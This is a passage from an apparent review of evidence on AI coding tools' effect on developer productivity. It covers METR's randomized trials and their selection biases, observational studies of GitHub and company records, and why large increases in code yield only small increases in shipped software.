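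The change from 19% more time in the first trial to 18% less in the second is probably not just chance. Judging by the published intervals, it is about 2.3 times its standard error. Better tools are one likely reason, but six of the original developers are also missing from the second estimate, and those who returned may have chosen different kinds of tasks. The gap between returning and new developers is only about one standard error, so it could be chance.

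### How refusals and withheld tasks bias the estimate

By late 2025, many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. One participant in the first trial wrote that he was torn because he wanted to help update the evidence but liked using AI. METR thinks the developers who refused mostly expected large gains from AI, although the lower pay probably also put some of them off (METR, 2026). Others took part but held back certain tasks. One developer admitted avoiding any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20 hours by hand, because he might have to do it without AI.

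An invented example shows how much this can matter. Ann and Ben each have ten tasks that take an hour each by hand. AI cuts six of Ann's tasks to 57 minutes each and her other four to 30, and it cuts all of Ben's to 30. Ben refuses to join the trial, and Ann submits only the six tasks on which AI helps her least.

| Tasks included | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
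| All of Ann's and Ben's | 1,200 | 762 | 36.5% less |
| All of Ann's | 600 | 462 | 23% less |
| Ann's six submitted tasks | 360 | 342 | 5% less |

Assigning tasks by coin flip accurately measures the effect for the six submitted tasks, but those tasks no longer represent the pair's work. Randomly assigning more tasks would only make the 5% estimate more precise.

This argument depends on AI actually saving the most time on the tasks developers withhold. The first trial provides some support, since developers could tell which tasks suited AI better even though they overestimated how much it would help. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds on the true gain. It also says selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

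Some developers also failed to finish tasks that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the hardest no-AI tasks, the ones they complete will look unusually quick, which again makes AI appear less useful. Controlling for the forecast removes only part of this bias, because it doesn't account for difficulties that nobody foresaw.

Other biases could make the estimated speedup too high. After months of relying on agents, a developer may have become slower at working by hand, or may resent it. AI would then appear to save more time even if she worked no faster with it than before. Becker and colleagues had raised the possibility of declining skills after the first trial. One developer in the second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. The estimates are therefore probably too low,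 but they are not strict lower bounds.

The 19% slowdown found in early 2025 probably no longer holds for developers like those in METR's trials. Both intervals in the second trial have an upper bound of a 9% slowdown, and if the main bias hides gains from AI, the true effect is even further from the original result. METR draws a similar conclusion from its conversations with participants, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how large the improvement is.

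### Several agents at once

Timing work done with an agent becomes harder when a developer runs several at once. Suppose she spends two hours supervising three agents, each working on a task that would have taken her an hour by hand. If she records two hours for each task, AI appears to have doubled her time. If she divides the two hours equally, each task took 40 minutes, a saving of a third. The second method gives the right total, but she can only guess how much attention each task received.

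The problem can also affect tasks done without AI. While an agent ran, some developers worked on an unrelated task, which could be one where AI was prohibited. Switching back to the agent would interrupt the manual work and might make it take longer. The comparison depends on the two kinds of task not affecting each other, and alternating between them breaks that condition.

METR reported two further problems. Some developers said the quality of their finished work, such as how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. Some also chose different kinds of tasks because they had agents, and METR (2026) later analyzed separately how this change affected measured gains. METR considered these problems less serious than the refusals and withheld tasks.

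### An independent reanalysis

METR published the data from the second trial, so outsiders could check whether AI's effect varied as the selection argument implies. The blogger TFD (2026) used a similar regression in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found that AI cut completion time by 6% across the whole sample.

TFD then separated the tasks by the developers' forecasts. The estimated saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This fits METR's concern, because developers would be most reluctant to submit tasks like those in the first group. But whether a task meets the cutoff depends on its length as well as its suitability for AI. A four-hour task with an expected saving of a quarter would qualify, while a 50-minute task with an expected saving of four-fifths would not. TFD also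 chose the cutoff after some experimenting suggested that high cutoffs produced bigger differences, and did not report confidence intervals.

The results also varied by developer. TFD used a model that estimates an effect for each person but pulls it towards the group average, which reduces the influence of people with few tasks. The largest saving for any developer was 25%.

TFD also makes a rough correction for the missing data. It assumes that half the relevant tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those in the sample that gained most, which raises the overall saving to 20%. TFD deliberately uses assumptions that favor a large gain and does not present 20% as a best guess.

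Even so, 20% may not be an upper limit. The correction estimates the missing gains from those seen in the sample, but people who refuse to work without AI may gain far more than anyone who agreed to do so. The developer who avoided 20-hour tasks expected AI to save 90% of his time on them. He may have been wrong, as developers were in the first trial, but his estimate could not be tested because he never submitted those tasks.

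### Trials without a no-AI group

METR considered several ways to redesign the study. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Assigning AI to people instead of tasks would stop developers from withholding tasks they might have to do without it. But some people would then have to do all their work without AI, so more might refuse to take part, and the results would be less precise. Giving everyone the same task would prevent developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but the study would lose the realism that set the first trial apart.

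METR took the last approach in a pilot published in November 2026, and no participant had to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active work to speed up, as much as possible, a program that fine-tunes (further trains) an AI model. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times, or 45% less human time.

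The pilot counted only people's active time, so hours when an agent ran by itself did not distort the result. But it measured the gain from replacing one model with a newer one and did not compare either with working by hand. Multiplying its factor of 1.8 by an estimate from the earlier trials would not provide that comparison, because developers in those trials were maintaining code they had known for years, while the pilot's participants were making one program faster and could measure their progress by running it.

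## Can records of developers' activity show what AI caused?

Studies of activity records don't require anyone to give up AI, so they avoid the refusals that undermined METR's second trial. But their estimates depend heavily on which other developers or periods researchers use to judge what would have happened without AI.

### Who adopts a tool, and when

Active developers tend to adopt new tools sooner. If developers who make 20 commits a month installed an assistant and those who make 10 did not, users would appear twice as productive as non-users even if the assistant had no effect.

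Comparing each user's output before and after adoption removes lasting differences like this one, but not the effect of adopting a tool at the start of a busy project. If a developer goes from 10 commits a month to 25 at that point, the tool would seem to have raised her output by 150%, even if the project explains the whole increase. Part of this bias is unavoidable, because a developer has to be working to install a tool, so her adoption date always falls in an active week. A date picked arbitrarily for a non-user may fall in a holiday.

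Demirer and colleagues call this activity bias, and they tried to remove it by matching adopters with similarly active developers. To check whether the matching had worked, they repeated the analysis for coding tools without AI, where a large apparent gain would have suggested bias. They estimate that autocomplete raised commits by 36%, which is still above the 13.6% that Cui and colleagues estimated from randomized trials. The two studies covered different developers, and chance may explain part of the gap, but some bias may also remain.

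Adopter bias can also hide a gain, for example if people turn to AI when they are falling behind.

### Subtracting the change in a comparison group

Because difference-in-differences subtracts the comparison group's change, it removes the influence of events that affect everyone, such as holidays.

In *Generative AI and labour productivity*, Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used this method to study CodeFuse, an assistant that the Chinese technology company Ant Group introduced in two departments in September 2023. They counted the lines of code that 335 programmers in those departments wrote in each two-week period. They compared these programmers with 884 others in departments that had not been told about the tool. The table shows the average logarithm of lines written.

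| Group | Six weeks before | Eight weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departments with CodeFuse | 6.46 | 6.79 | +0.33 |
| Other departments | 6.44 | 6.24 | −0.20 |
| Difference | 0.02 | 0.55 | **0.53** |

Gambacorta and colleagues attribute the fall in the other departments to a week-long public holiday in October. If the holiday reduced output equally in every department, the rise of 0.33 understates the effect of CodeFuse, and 0.53 is the better estimate. They treat this difference in logs as a 53% increase, but the exact conversion (e^0.53 − 1) gives about 70%. The same conversion turns the before-and-after rise of 0.33 into 39%.

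The researchers then matched programmers with similar earlier output, job level and experience, and estimated a gain of 55%. This figure is also a difference in logarithms, so the actual percentage increase would be about 73%. The gain was statistically significant only among programmers with a year's experience or less.

Code that CodeFuse wrote directly accounted for 11 to 18 points of the 55. Gambacorta and colleagues attribute the rest to time programmers saved, but they calculated it by subtraction, so it also includes anything else that raised output in the two departments. Studying many programmers does little to prevent this, because a deadline can affect a whole department at once. Ant Group also did not give CodeFuse to programmers at random. Gambacorta and colleagues call the study a field experiment, but Gambacorta calls it a quasi-experiment in a set of slides.

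### Would both groups have changed alike?

The subtraction works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. It can hold even if one group starts well ahead of the other.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the tool, so researchers check whether the gap between adopters and non-adopters was constant before adoption. In an event study, they estimate how much the gap in each period before and after adoption differs from the gap in a baseline period, often the last one before adoption. If the differences are close to zero before adoption and large afterward, AI is a plausible cause. If the gap was already growing before adoption, something else probably contributed.

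This check can miss serious problems. In noisy data, a real trend may look like chance. Matching people on their earlier output makes their earlier trends look alike, even if they would have diverged later without AI. A burst of work that begins in the same week as adoption doesn't show up in the earlier periods. For instance, if Ant Group's two departments had worked through the October holiday on an urgent project, their output might have held steady without CodeFuse, in which case the true effect would be 39%, not 70%.

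### Access that developers did not choose

Adopter bias is a smaller concern when someone else decides who gets the tool for reasons unrelated to how busy people are. Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-Source Innovation*, found such a case in the early version of Copilot. GitHub supported Python but not R, two programming languages used heavily for data analysis, although the underlying model could handle both.

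The researchers matched 1,187 Python packages (reusable collections of code) with the same number of R packages that had been similarly active. They treated October 2021 as Copilot's launch date and counted each package's commits per quarter from two years before then to the end of 2022. They stopped there because ChatGPT gave R programmers an assistant too. In the quarters before the launch, commits to the Python and R packages did not differ significantly.

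Commits to Python and R packages might still have diverged for other reasons, so Yeverechyahu and colleagues also compared the Python packages with their own records from 2016 to 2018. The table gives the estimated increase in commits, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Method | Python compared with R | Python compared with its own earlier years |
|---|---|---|
| Standard difference-in-differences | 39.6% (29% to 50%) | 27.1% (9% to 46%) |
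| Only packages with complete records | 31.9% (21% to 43%) | 25.3% (4% to 47%) |
| Synthetic comparison group | 28.4% (18% to 39%) | 20.1% (0% to 40%) |

For the last row, the researchers weighted the comparison packages so that their combined history more closely matched that of the Python packages. This gave the lowest estimate in both columns. The range of 28% to 40% in their abstract covers only the comparison with R.

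All six estimates are positive, which is fairly good evidence that activity in Python rose more than it otherwise would have. But the two columns aren't fully independent, because both use data from the same Python packages after the launch. Anything else that increased Python activity in 2022 would raise every figure in the table.

The estimates also seem large for the effect of making Copilot available, since many contributors to these packages presumably did not use it. If Copilot users made half the commits, the increases in the comparison with R would require their output to have risen by 57% to 79%. Cui and colleagues estimated a 26% rise in pull requests among users of a similar tool. Copilot may have helped volunteers more than employees, or attracted new contributors to Python projects, but Python and R may also have differed in ways that matching did not remove.

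*Generative AI and Distributed Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) studies the effect of a different decision by GitHub. The company gives free Copilot access to maintainers, the people who run open-source projects, if their project ranks high enough on an internal list. Maintainers don't know their rank, so they can't adjust their work to qualify. Projects just above and just below the cutoff should be very similar, so a jump in maintainers' activity at the cutoff is probably due to free access. This method is called a regression discontinuity design.

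The researchers followed 187,489 maintainers every week from July 2022 to July 2024. Those with free access to an AI coding assistant spent a larger share of their activity on coding and a smaller share on project management, mainly because they did less problem-solving with other people. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated the resulting increase in commits at 5.5%.

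Some of that increase may therefore reflect a change in duties. A maintainer who answers fewer questions and writes more code makes more commits, even if she codes no faster. But maintainers below the cutoff could buy Copilot for $10 a month or use ChatGPT, so the comparison probably understates the difference between using AI and not using it. GitHub supported the study financially, and a GitHub employee and a Microsoft researcher were among its authors.

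### The same developer in different quarters

Most of these studies record who had access to AI but not how much they used it. Daniotti's team instead tried to detect AI-written code. They trained a classifier on human-written and AI-written Python functions (self-contained blocks of code). People wrote the human functions in 2018, before capable assistants existed. To create the AI functions, one language model described each human function in English and another wrote new code from the description. Given one human and one AI function from outside its training data, the classifier rated the AI function as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time.

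Daniotti et al. (2026), the version of the study that *Science* published, covers 100,097 US developers from 2019 to 2024. The researchers compared each developer's commits across quarters:

commits = developer's usual level + general level that quarter + β × share of functions written by AI + other influences

The first term removes lasting differences between developers, and the second removes changes that affect everyone. β is the change in commits that accompanies a change in AI use. By the end of 2024, AI wrote about 29% of US developers' functions. An increase in AI use from zero to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits on average and 6.2% more among senior developers, but no significant increase among early-career developers. The average increase was 2.4% in the preprint.

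The classifier's errors probably make these figures too low. If it mislabels functions at random, some quarters with heavy AI use will be recorded as light, and some with light use as heavy, which weakens the measured relationship between AI use and output. Daniotti et al. found substantially larger effects when they corrected for this. They also ran a placebo test on the years before AI tools existed, when any function the classifier flagged as AI-written had to be a mistake. Those mistakes did not predict how much developers produced.

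The placebo test cannot rule out bias from bursts of work. A developer may use more AI in the quarter when she starts a new project, and commit more code because the project is new. The design is, in the preprint's words, "not optimized for identifying causal effects". The 3.6% figure is best read as an association. Misclassification probably makes it too small, and bursts of work may make it too large.

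### Agents and faster reviews

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago provided early evidence on agents by studying organizations that used Cursor. These organizations merged 39% more pull requests after Cursor introduced its agent, according to Plushcap's *The productivity impact of coding agents*, a summary of a company post. Demirer and colleagues count the 2026 version of Sarkar's paper among studies that found gains of 35% to 40%. According to the trade publication LeadDev, users asked the agent to write code in nearly two-thirds of their first messages.

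A vendor's release date is a better starting point than the day a developer installs a tool, because a release is unlikely to coincide with a busy period at every customer. But the organizations had chosen Cursor, and if companies that buy AI tools early are also growing faster than others, they would merge more pull requests even without an agent.

Without a comparison group, changes that would have happened anyway can look like effects of AI. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories (projects hosted on GitHub) before and after agents began contributing there. Code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But Awan found the same changes among 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity, and attributes them to wider trends in software development.

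Some differences remained after accounting for changes in the comparison group of repositories. Pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer after agents arrived, and testing improved slightly. The longer descriptions may reveal little about developers' own habits if agents wrote them.

Even the result on reviews has another possible explanation. Reviewers in the comparison repositories may have used AI privately, for example by asking a chatbot to check code. If AI made reviews faster in both groups, subtracting one group's change in review speed from the other's would remove a real effect of AI. A comparison group shows what AI caused only if its members don't use AI, and developers who don't use it are increasingly hard to find.

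### Developers, projects and companies

The studies also differ in whose output they count and what they mean by exposure to AI. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*, for example, is a project-level study that combines GitHub's private data on Copilot use with public project records. It puts the rise in code contributions at 5.9%.

| Study | Whose output | Exposure to AI | Estimated increase |
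|---|---|---|---|
| Gambacorta and colleagues | Programmers | Department received CodeFuse | 55% in lines of code |
| Yeverechyahu and colleagues | Packages | Copilot supported the language | 20% to 40% in commits |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Maintainers | Free access to Copilot | 5.5% in commits |
| *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* | Projects | Copilot use | 5.9% in code contributions |
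| Daniotti et al. | Developers | AI wrote 29% of functions instead of none | 3.6% in commits |
| Sarkar | Organizations | Cursor's agent arrived | 39% in merged pull requests |

The measured effect of an AI agent can depend on whether a study looks at individuals or whole teams. In a hypothetical team, ten developers each make ten commits a week. Two adopt an agent and rise to 15, while the other eight fall to 9.5 because they spend time reviewing the extra changes. The adopters' output grows by 50%, but the team's grows by only 6%, from 100 commits to 106. A difference-in-differences comparison between adopters and teammates would give 55%, because it adds the teammates' loss to the adopters' gain. The Microsoft study by Murphy-Hill and colleagues could be biased in the same way, since it compared adopters with coworkers.

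Project and company totals include such effects on colleagues, but they also change when people join or leave. If Copilot attracts new volunteers to a project, the project's commits can rise even if nobody works faster. Hiring likewise raises company totals.

Estimates also depend on how much developers use AI. If the relationship that Daniotti et al. found were the same at every level of use, a developer who went from writing no functions with AI to writing all of them with AI would make about 12% more commits (3.6% divided by 0.29). In the preprint, Daniotti et al. instead scaled trial results down to compare them with their own, multiplying time savings of 21% to 55% by an AI share of 30% to get 6.3% to 16.5%. But people in those trials did not have AI write all their code, so the savings already reflected partial use. The multiplication counts partial use twice and makes the trial results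 look closer to the 2.4% estimate than they are.

Study design alone has not so far explained why results differ. Maier and colleagues found no significant difference between the results of randomized and non-randomized studies (p = 0.20), but only four of their 14 productivity studies were non-randomized, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

### What public code leaves out

Many of these studies count only public work on GitHub, while most professional developers also write private code for an employer. Suppose a developer makes 40 private commits and 5 public ones each month, and AI lets her make 10% more in total. Her public commits rise by 90% if she spends all the saved time on her public project, but not at all if she spends it on her job.

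Public code could show larger or smaller gains from AI than private code does. Developers have a reason to spend spare time on public code, because future employers can look at it. But companies may pay for better tools and training than volunteers have, which would make the gains larger in private code. Demirer and colleagues checked some of their results against limited data on AI use in private repositories. Fiona Chen and James Stratton avoided the problem by analyzing company records covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. The records came from Jellyfish, a firm that sells software for tracking engineering work, and companies that pay to track their engineers may not be typical either.

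## Why does much more code bring only a little more shipped software?

Developers who adopt AI tools write far more code but release only slightly more software. Demirer and colleagues measured this gap in public GitHub records and app stores. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) reports a similar gap in company records. The main cause is probably that people still have to review and finish what AI writes, but part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted code and releases.

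### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues used different evidence to determine when developers adopted each kind of tool. For autocomplete, they used Copilot subscriptions from 2022, when a subscription included no other AI tool. For Claude Code, they looked for a developer's first commit to a file named CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads when it starts. Autonomous agents were easier to spot because they open pull requests under recognizable names.

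The researchers then matched each adopter with someone from a year earlier who had opened a pull request on the same date or in the same week and had made a similar number of commits over the previous 11 weeks. They expressed each person's output as a percentage of that person's earlier average, and subtracted the match's change from the adopter's. Output jumps in the first weeks while people try out a tool, so the main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30.

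The researchers used a different method for autonomous agents. An agent has no commits before adoption, so they compared its commits with the developer's own earlier output, without matching. If the agent took over work the developer would have done anyway, her other commits would fall, and those count towards the estimate for interactive agents.

The table shows the estimated increases. The last column is for Docker, a tool without AI that the researchers used as a check.

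| Weekly outcome | Autocomplete alone | Interactive agents alone | Autonomous agents alone | All three combined | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% | 183% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% | 68% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% | 23% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% | 22% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% | 4% |
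| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% | 12% |

The combined increase in commits is about 40% with autocomplete alone, 140% when interactive agents are added, and 180% when autonomous agents are added as well. These totals match the sums of the separate estimates for each tool, which come from different people. The autocomplete users subscribed in 2022, and the agent users started in 2025. If agents instead multiply the output of someone who already has autocomplete, the combined increase would be about 230% for commits and about 33% for releases.

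The effect shrinks at almost every step from code to release, with two exceptions. Autocomplete raised the number of projects slightly more than the number of pull requests, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Autonomous agents raised pull requests much more than commits, presumably because they open pull requests themselves. These agents can't publish a release, so the combined 30% adds only the estimates for autocomplete and interactive agents.

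The 20% for interactive agents also combines very different results for different products. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code adopters, but by only about 1% among users of Copilot's interactive agent and not at all among Codex users. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether these differences come from the tools or from the people who chose them.

### How reliable are these figures?

To check whether their matching left any bias, Demirer and colleagues looked at two tools without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which lets developers reproduce the same software environment on different machines. Commits rose by 14% after people subscribed to GitHub Pro, which could be due to chance, and by 23% after they adopted Docker. Part of that 23% may well be a real gain in productivity from Docker, so the researchers treat it as the most that bias could add. Subtracting it from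 the 109% for interactive agents leaves a gain of 86%.

The comparison with Docker is much less reassuring for autocomplete. Docker adopters increased their files, pull requests and releases by more than autocomplete adopters did, and their lines of code by nearly as much, so bias could account for the whole 10% rise in releases after autocomplete. The Docker increases also get smaller from lines of code (183%) to releases (12%), so that pattern alone is not evidence of an effect of AI.

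The averages give someone who rarely codes the same weight as someone who codes all day. If one developer goes from 2 commits a week to 4 and another from 40 to 44, their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 14% more commits. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter. In an alternative analysis, the tenth of developers with the most commits gained only 12%, and the tenth with the most releases did not gain.

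The way the researchers counted releases could make the gap look smaller than it is. For each week, they credited a developer with one release for every project that issued one, if she had worked on that project in the past twelve weeks. A developer who contributes to more projects therefore gets credit for more releases, even if no project ships faster and other people do the releasing. With interactive agents, the number of projects rose by 26% and releases by 20%, so wider participation might explain the entire increase in releases.

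The gap could also look too large because the release estimates include only developers who had a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, about 12% of the agent adopters in the commit estimates. This excludes anyone who shipped a first release with AI's help. The remaining developers are probably more active than average, and active developers gained less at every stage. Their commits may have risen by well under 109%, so their drop from commits to releases may be smaller than the table suggests.

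### New apps without new users

Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether more software reached the public. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps each month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026, though that growth began in 2024, before agents were common. New apps on Google Play declined for a long time, to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

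Total use of the new apps did not rise. For each month's new apps, the researchers added up downloads over the apps' first three months. Apple doesn't publish downloads, so they counted ratings for its apps instead. Between 2024 and 2025, the totals were roughly stable for Apple and Google and kept falling for Chrome. Over 2025, the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%.

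The number of successful apps can rise even when the share that succeed falls. If the number of new iPhone apps doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 a month while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would rise from 10,500 to 14,000. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps brought users little benefit, but they acknowledge that ratings and downloads are rough measures of value. An app can be very useful to a few people. Users also have limited time and attention, so total use might stay flat even if the new apps were as good as the old ones.

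### What happened inside companies

Chen and Stratton used Jellyfish's records to study private company code. The August 2026 version of their paper covers about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Because firms adopted AI at different times, the researchers could compare changes at adopters with changes at firms that adopted later or never. They assume the timing depended on things like security checks and legal approval, not on how fast a firm was growing.

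Autocomplete and chat tools raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, and all three increases were significant. These are averages over a whole firm, including engineers who never used the tools, which is one reason they are so much lower than the GitHub estimates for individual adopters.

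Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved issues in Jira, a program that companies use to track tasks. An issue counts as resolved once the code is in use. They also counted epics, which are whole features or projects made up of many issues. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but neither rise was statistically significant, and the researchers could rule out an increase in output of more than 12%.

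That result does not show that there was no effect. A 12% rise would be about half the rise in pull requests, and many companies would welcome it. It would also be consistent with the GitHub results. If half of a firm's engineers used agents and each shipped 20% more, the firm's total would rise by 10%.

Productivity could also rise without more output if a firm needed fewer engineers for the same work. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment, but their estimate for engineers is too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 13.8%. If a firm's output stayed flat after a fall that large, each remaining engineer would be producing 16% more.

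The blogger Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that Chen and Stratton updated the paper in November 2026 with data up to August from 655 firms. Woodruff reads the new version as further evidence that people can't review code as fast as AI helps them write it.

### Longer reviews

Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the paper, reports that requested changes per pull request nearly doubled, while pull requests stayed about the same size. The paper's averages fit the claim about size, since 30% more lines spread over 23% more pull requests makes each one only about 6% longer.

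Larger changes therefore can't explain much of the delay. The code may need more correction, or reviewers may trust it less and check it more carefully. Some firms may also have tightened their approval requirements after outages, which Pipeline Mag mentions as a possible cause of part of the effect.

Jellyfish had described the opposite trend in January 2026, reporting that pull requests were moving through companies' pipelines faster and that code quality did not seem to be suffering. That post accompanied a preliminary version of the paper, which covered fewer firms and an earlier period. The August version links the review delays to agents, so the two accounts may describe different generations of tools.

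*AI Engineering Report 2026* (Faros, 2026) found much larger delays. Faros sells software for analyzing engineering work, so it benefits if managers worry about hidden bottlenecks. It used two years of records from 22,000 developers to compare each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. The median time a pull request spent in review rose by 441.5%. The median wait before anyone began reviewing rose by 156.6%, and 31.3% more pull requests went through without review.

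These comparisons have no control group, and Faros reported only measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so its report would omit any outcome that AI left unchanged. This may help explain why Faros found that developers completed 66% more epics, while Chen and Stratton found no significant rise. Roughly 10% of the Faros data covers deployments (when new code goes live). In that data, teams deployed about 11% less often when their AI use was high than when it was low.

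Faros also disagrees with DORA, a Google research program, about whether good engineering practices protect companies when they adopt AI. By Faros's account, DORA's 2025 report concluded from surveys that they offer some protection, because AI amplifies an organization's existing strengths and weaknesses. Faros found the same deterioration in well-run organizations as in others. But it had no comparable organizations that used little AI, so it can't show how much of that deterioration AI caused.

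### A model of the bottleneck

Demirer and colleagues describe software production as a chain of stages, each combining the previous stage's output with further effort, mostly human. How much of a gain at one stage carries through to the next depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. If the elasticity is zero, a stage needs its inputs in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine for each body. If it is above one, plentiful code could largely make up for a lack of reviewers.

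Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, and people put the same effort into the next stage as before. The next stage's output then grows by the factor

growth factor = [w × A^r + (1 − w)]^(1/r), where r = (elasticity − 1) ÷ elasticity

The weight w is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when the work coming into it rises by 1%, for small changes.

With an elasticity of 0.25, r is −3. If incoming work and human effort have equal weight, w is 0.5. When incoming work grows to 2.8 times its old level, as commits did on GitHub, the bracket comes to 0.5 × 2.8^−3 + 0.5, or about 0.523. Raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.24, so output rises by 24%. Even if incoming work grew without limit, the first term would fall to zero and output would reach 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26 times its old level. This ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity. With equal weights, it is 2 times the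 old level at an elasticity of 0.5 and 8 times at 0.75.

Demirer and colleagues use equal weights only in an illustration in the paper's appendix. Their main calculation uses a weight of 0.75 and an elasticity of 0.25, the values that best reproduce the autocomplete results. They also apply the formula once per stage, so the losses accumulate. The table compares the measured gains with those the formula gives for these rounded values.

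| Stage | Measured gain, autocomplete | Gain in the model | Gain in the model with unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 228% (starting point) | unlimited |
| Files | 51% | 54% | 59% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 9% |

In this model, unlimited code would raise releases by only 9%, about as much as autocomplete already has. Interactive agents raised them by 20%, so they must also help at later stages, for example by summarizing changes or pointing reviewers to the parts that matter. If the model is right, a tool that speeds up review or testing would increase releases more than one that writes code even faster.

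The model fits the autocomplete figures well, but those figures are the most similar to Docker's. Applied to Docker's 183% rise in lines, the same two values give gains of 29% in commits, 19% in pull requests and 9% in releases, compared with measured gains of 23%, 22% and 12%. The elasticity of 0.25 may therefore describe how any surge in coding shrinks at each later stage in these records, whatever caused it. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylized and the calculation suggestive.

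The assumption that people don't change how they spend their time also matters. Suppose a developer finishes 20 features in a 40-hour week, spending an hour coding each one and an hour reviewing and testing it. Then AI halves the coding time. If she still spends 20 hours on review and testing, she still finishes 20 features. If she moves some of her coding time to review and testing, she can finish almost 27, at an hour and a half each.

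Companies may find this difficult, because the engineers who save time coding are not always allowed to approve changes. Pipeline Mag recounts one of Chen and Stratton's interviews, in which a junior engineer described a project where one senior colleague had to approve everything. That colleague could look at the junior engineer's work only about once a week, so faster coding would just have left more changes waiting for approval.

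In Chen and Stratton's model, AI can change the quality of the code as well as the amount. If the number of pull requests rose by 23% and each took 10% longer to review, total review work would rise by 35%. A company that kept the same number of reviewers could then finish less than before.

### Other explanations for the gap

Agents tend to write wordier code than people do, so lines of code can rise without any extra work getting done. Demirer and colleagues reply that wordiness can't raise the number of commits or pull requests. Developers might still split the same work into more commits, which would widen the gap between commits and releases. The researchers checked for this and found that the average commit had no fewer lines after adoption. But if AI makes code wordier, a commit can hold less work and still have as many lines, so the check doesn't rule out splitting. Inflated counts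 could therefore plausibly explain part of the gap on GitHub. They are less likely to explain the smaller gap inside companies, where lines and pull requests rose by similar amounts.

**Delay.** A feature can take months to reach users, and agents were new for most of the period in both studies. On GitHub, releases rose gradually after adoption and might have continued to rise beyond week 30. Jellyfish also suggested that it might be too early to see results in companies. If new code is only delayed by three months, releases will eventually rise as much as coding did. But if review is a bottleneck, and a team writes twelve pull requests a week but can review only ten, the backlog grows by two every week and releases never catch up. The longer reviews at Chen and Stratton's firms fit a bottleneck, but a few more years of data would distinguish the two explanations more clearly.

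Releases may have become larger or better, which a count of releases would miss because it treats a small repair and a complete redesign as equal. Chen and Stratton tested for an increase in size by training a program to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no sign that the average issue had grown. The test depends on the accuracy of the predictions, and it may miss improvements that don't make an issue take longer, such as better documentation. Jellyfish suggested that engineers might be spending the saved time on testing or cleaning up old code. The app-store figures can't rule out such improvements either, because they cover only new apps, while much of a developer's work goes into updating existing ones.

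Some of the extra code may go into software that these studies don't count. Demirer and colleagues could see only public work, and found that about three-quarters of the people using Copilot's autonomous agent used it solely in private repositories. Chen and Stratton had records of private company code, but they counted finished work only if someone had created an issue for it. An engineer who has an agent write a small program to sort her own test results may never create one. Demirer and colleagues also left out tools such as Replit and Lovable, which mainly serve people who aren't developers. If a sales manager uses one of them to build a program for tracking her own orders, it will probably never have a release, a Jira issue or a place in an app store.

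## How does the answer change when code quality and upkeep are counted?

After teams ship code, they still have to fix its bugs, adapt it when other software changes, and understand it before they can add to it. Most productivity studies end before this work begins, and Maier and colleagues pooled only completion times, commits and lines of code. Studies that followed projects for longer mostly found that code became more complex after the projects adopted AI tools. It is less clear whether this makes the code harder to maintain, and the main trial to test that directly found no significant difference.

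### Five meanings of quality

| Meaning | Typical measure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Passing tests | Share of changes that pass automatic tests | Tests check only what their authors thought of |
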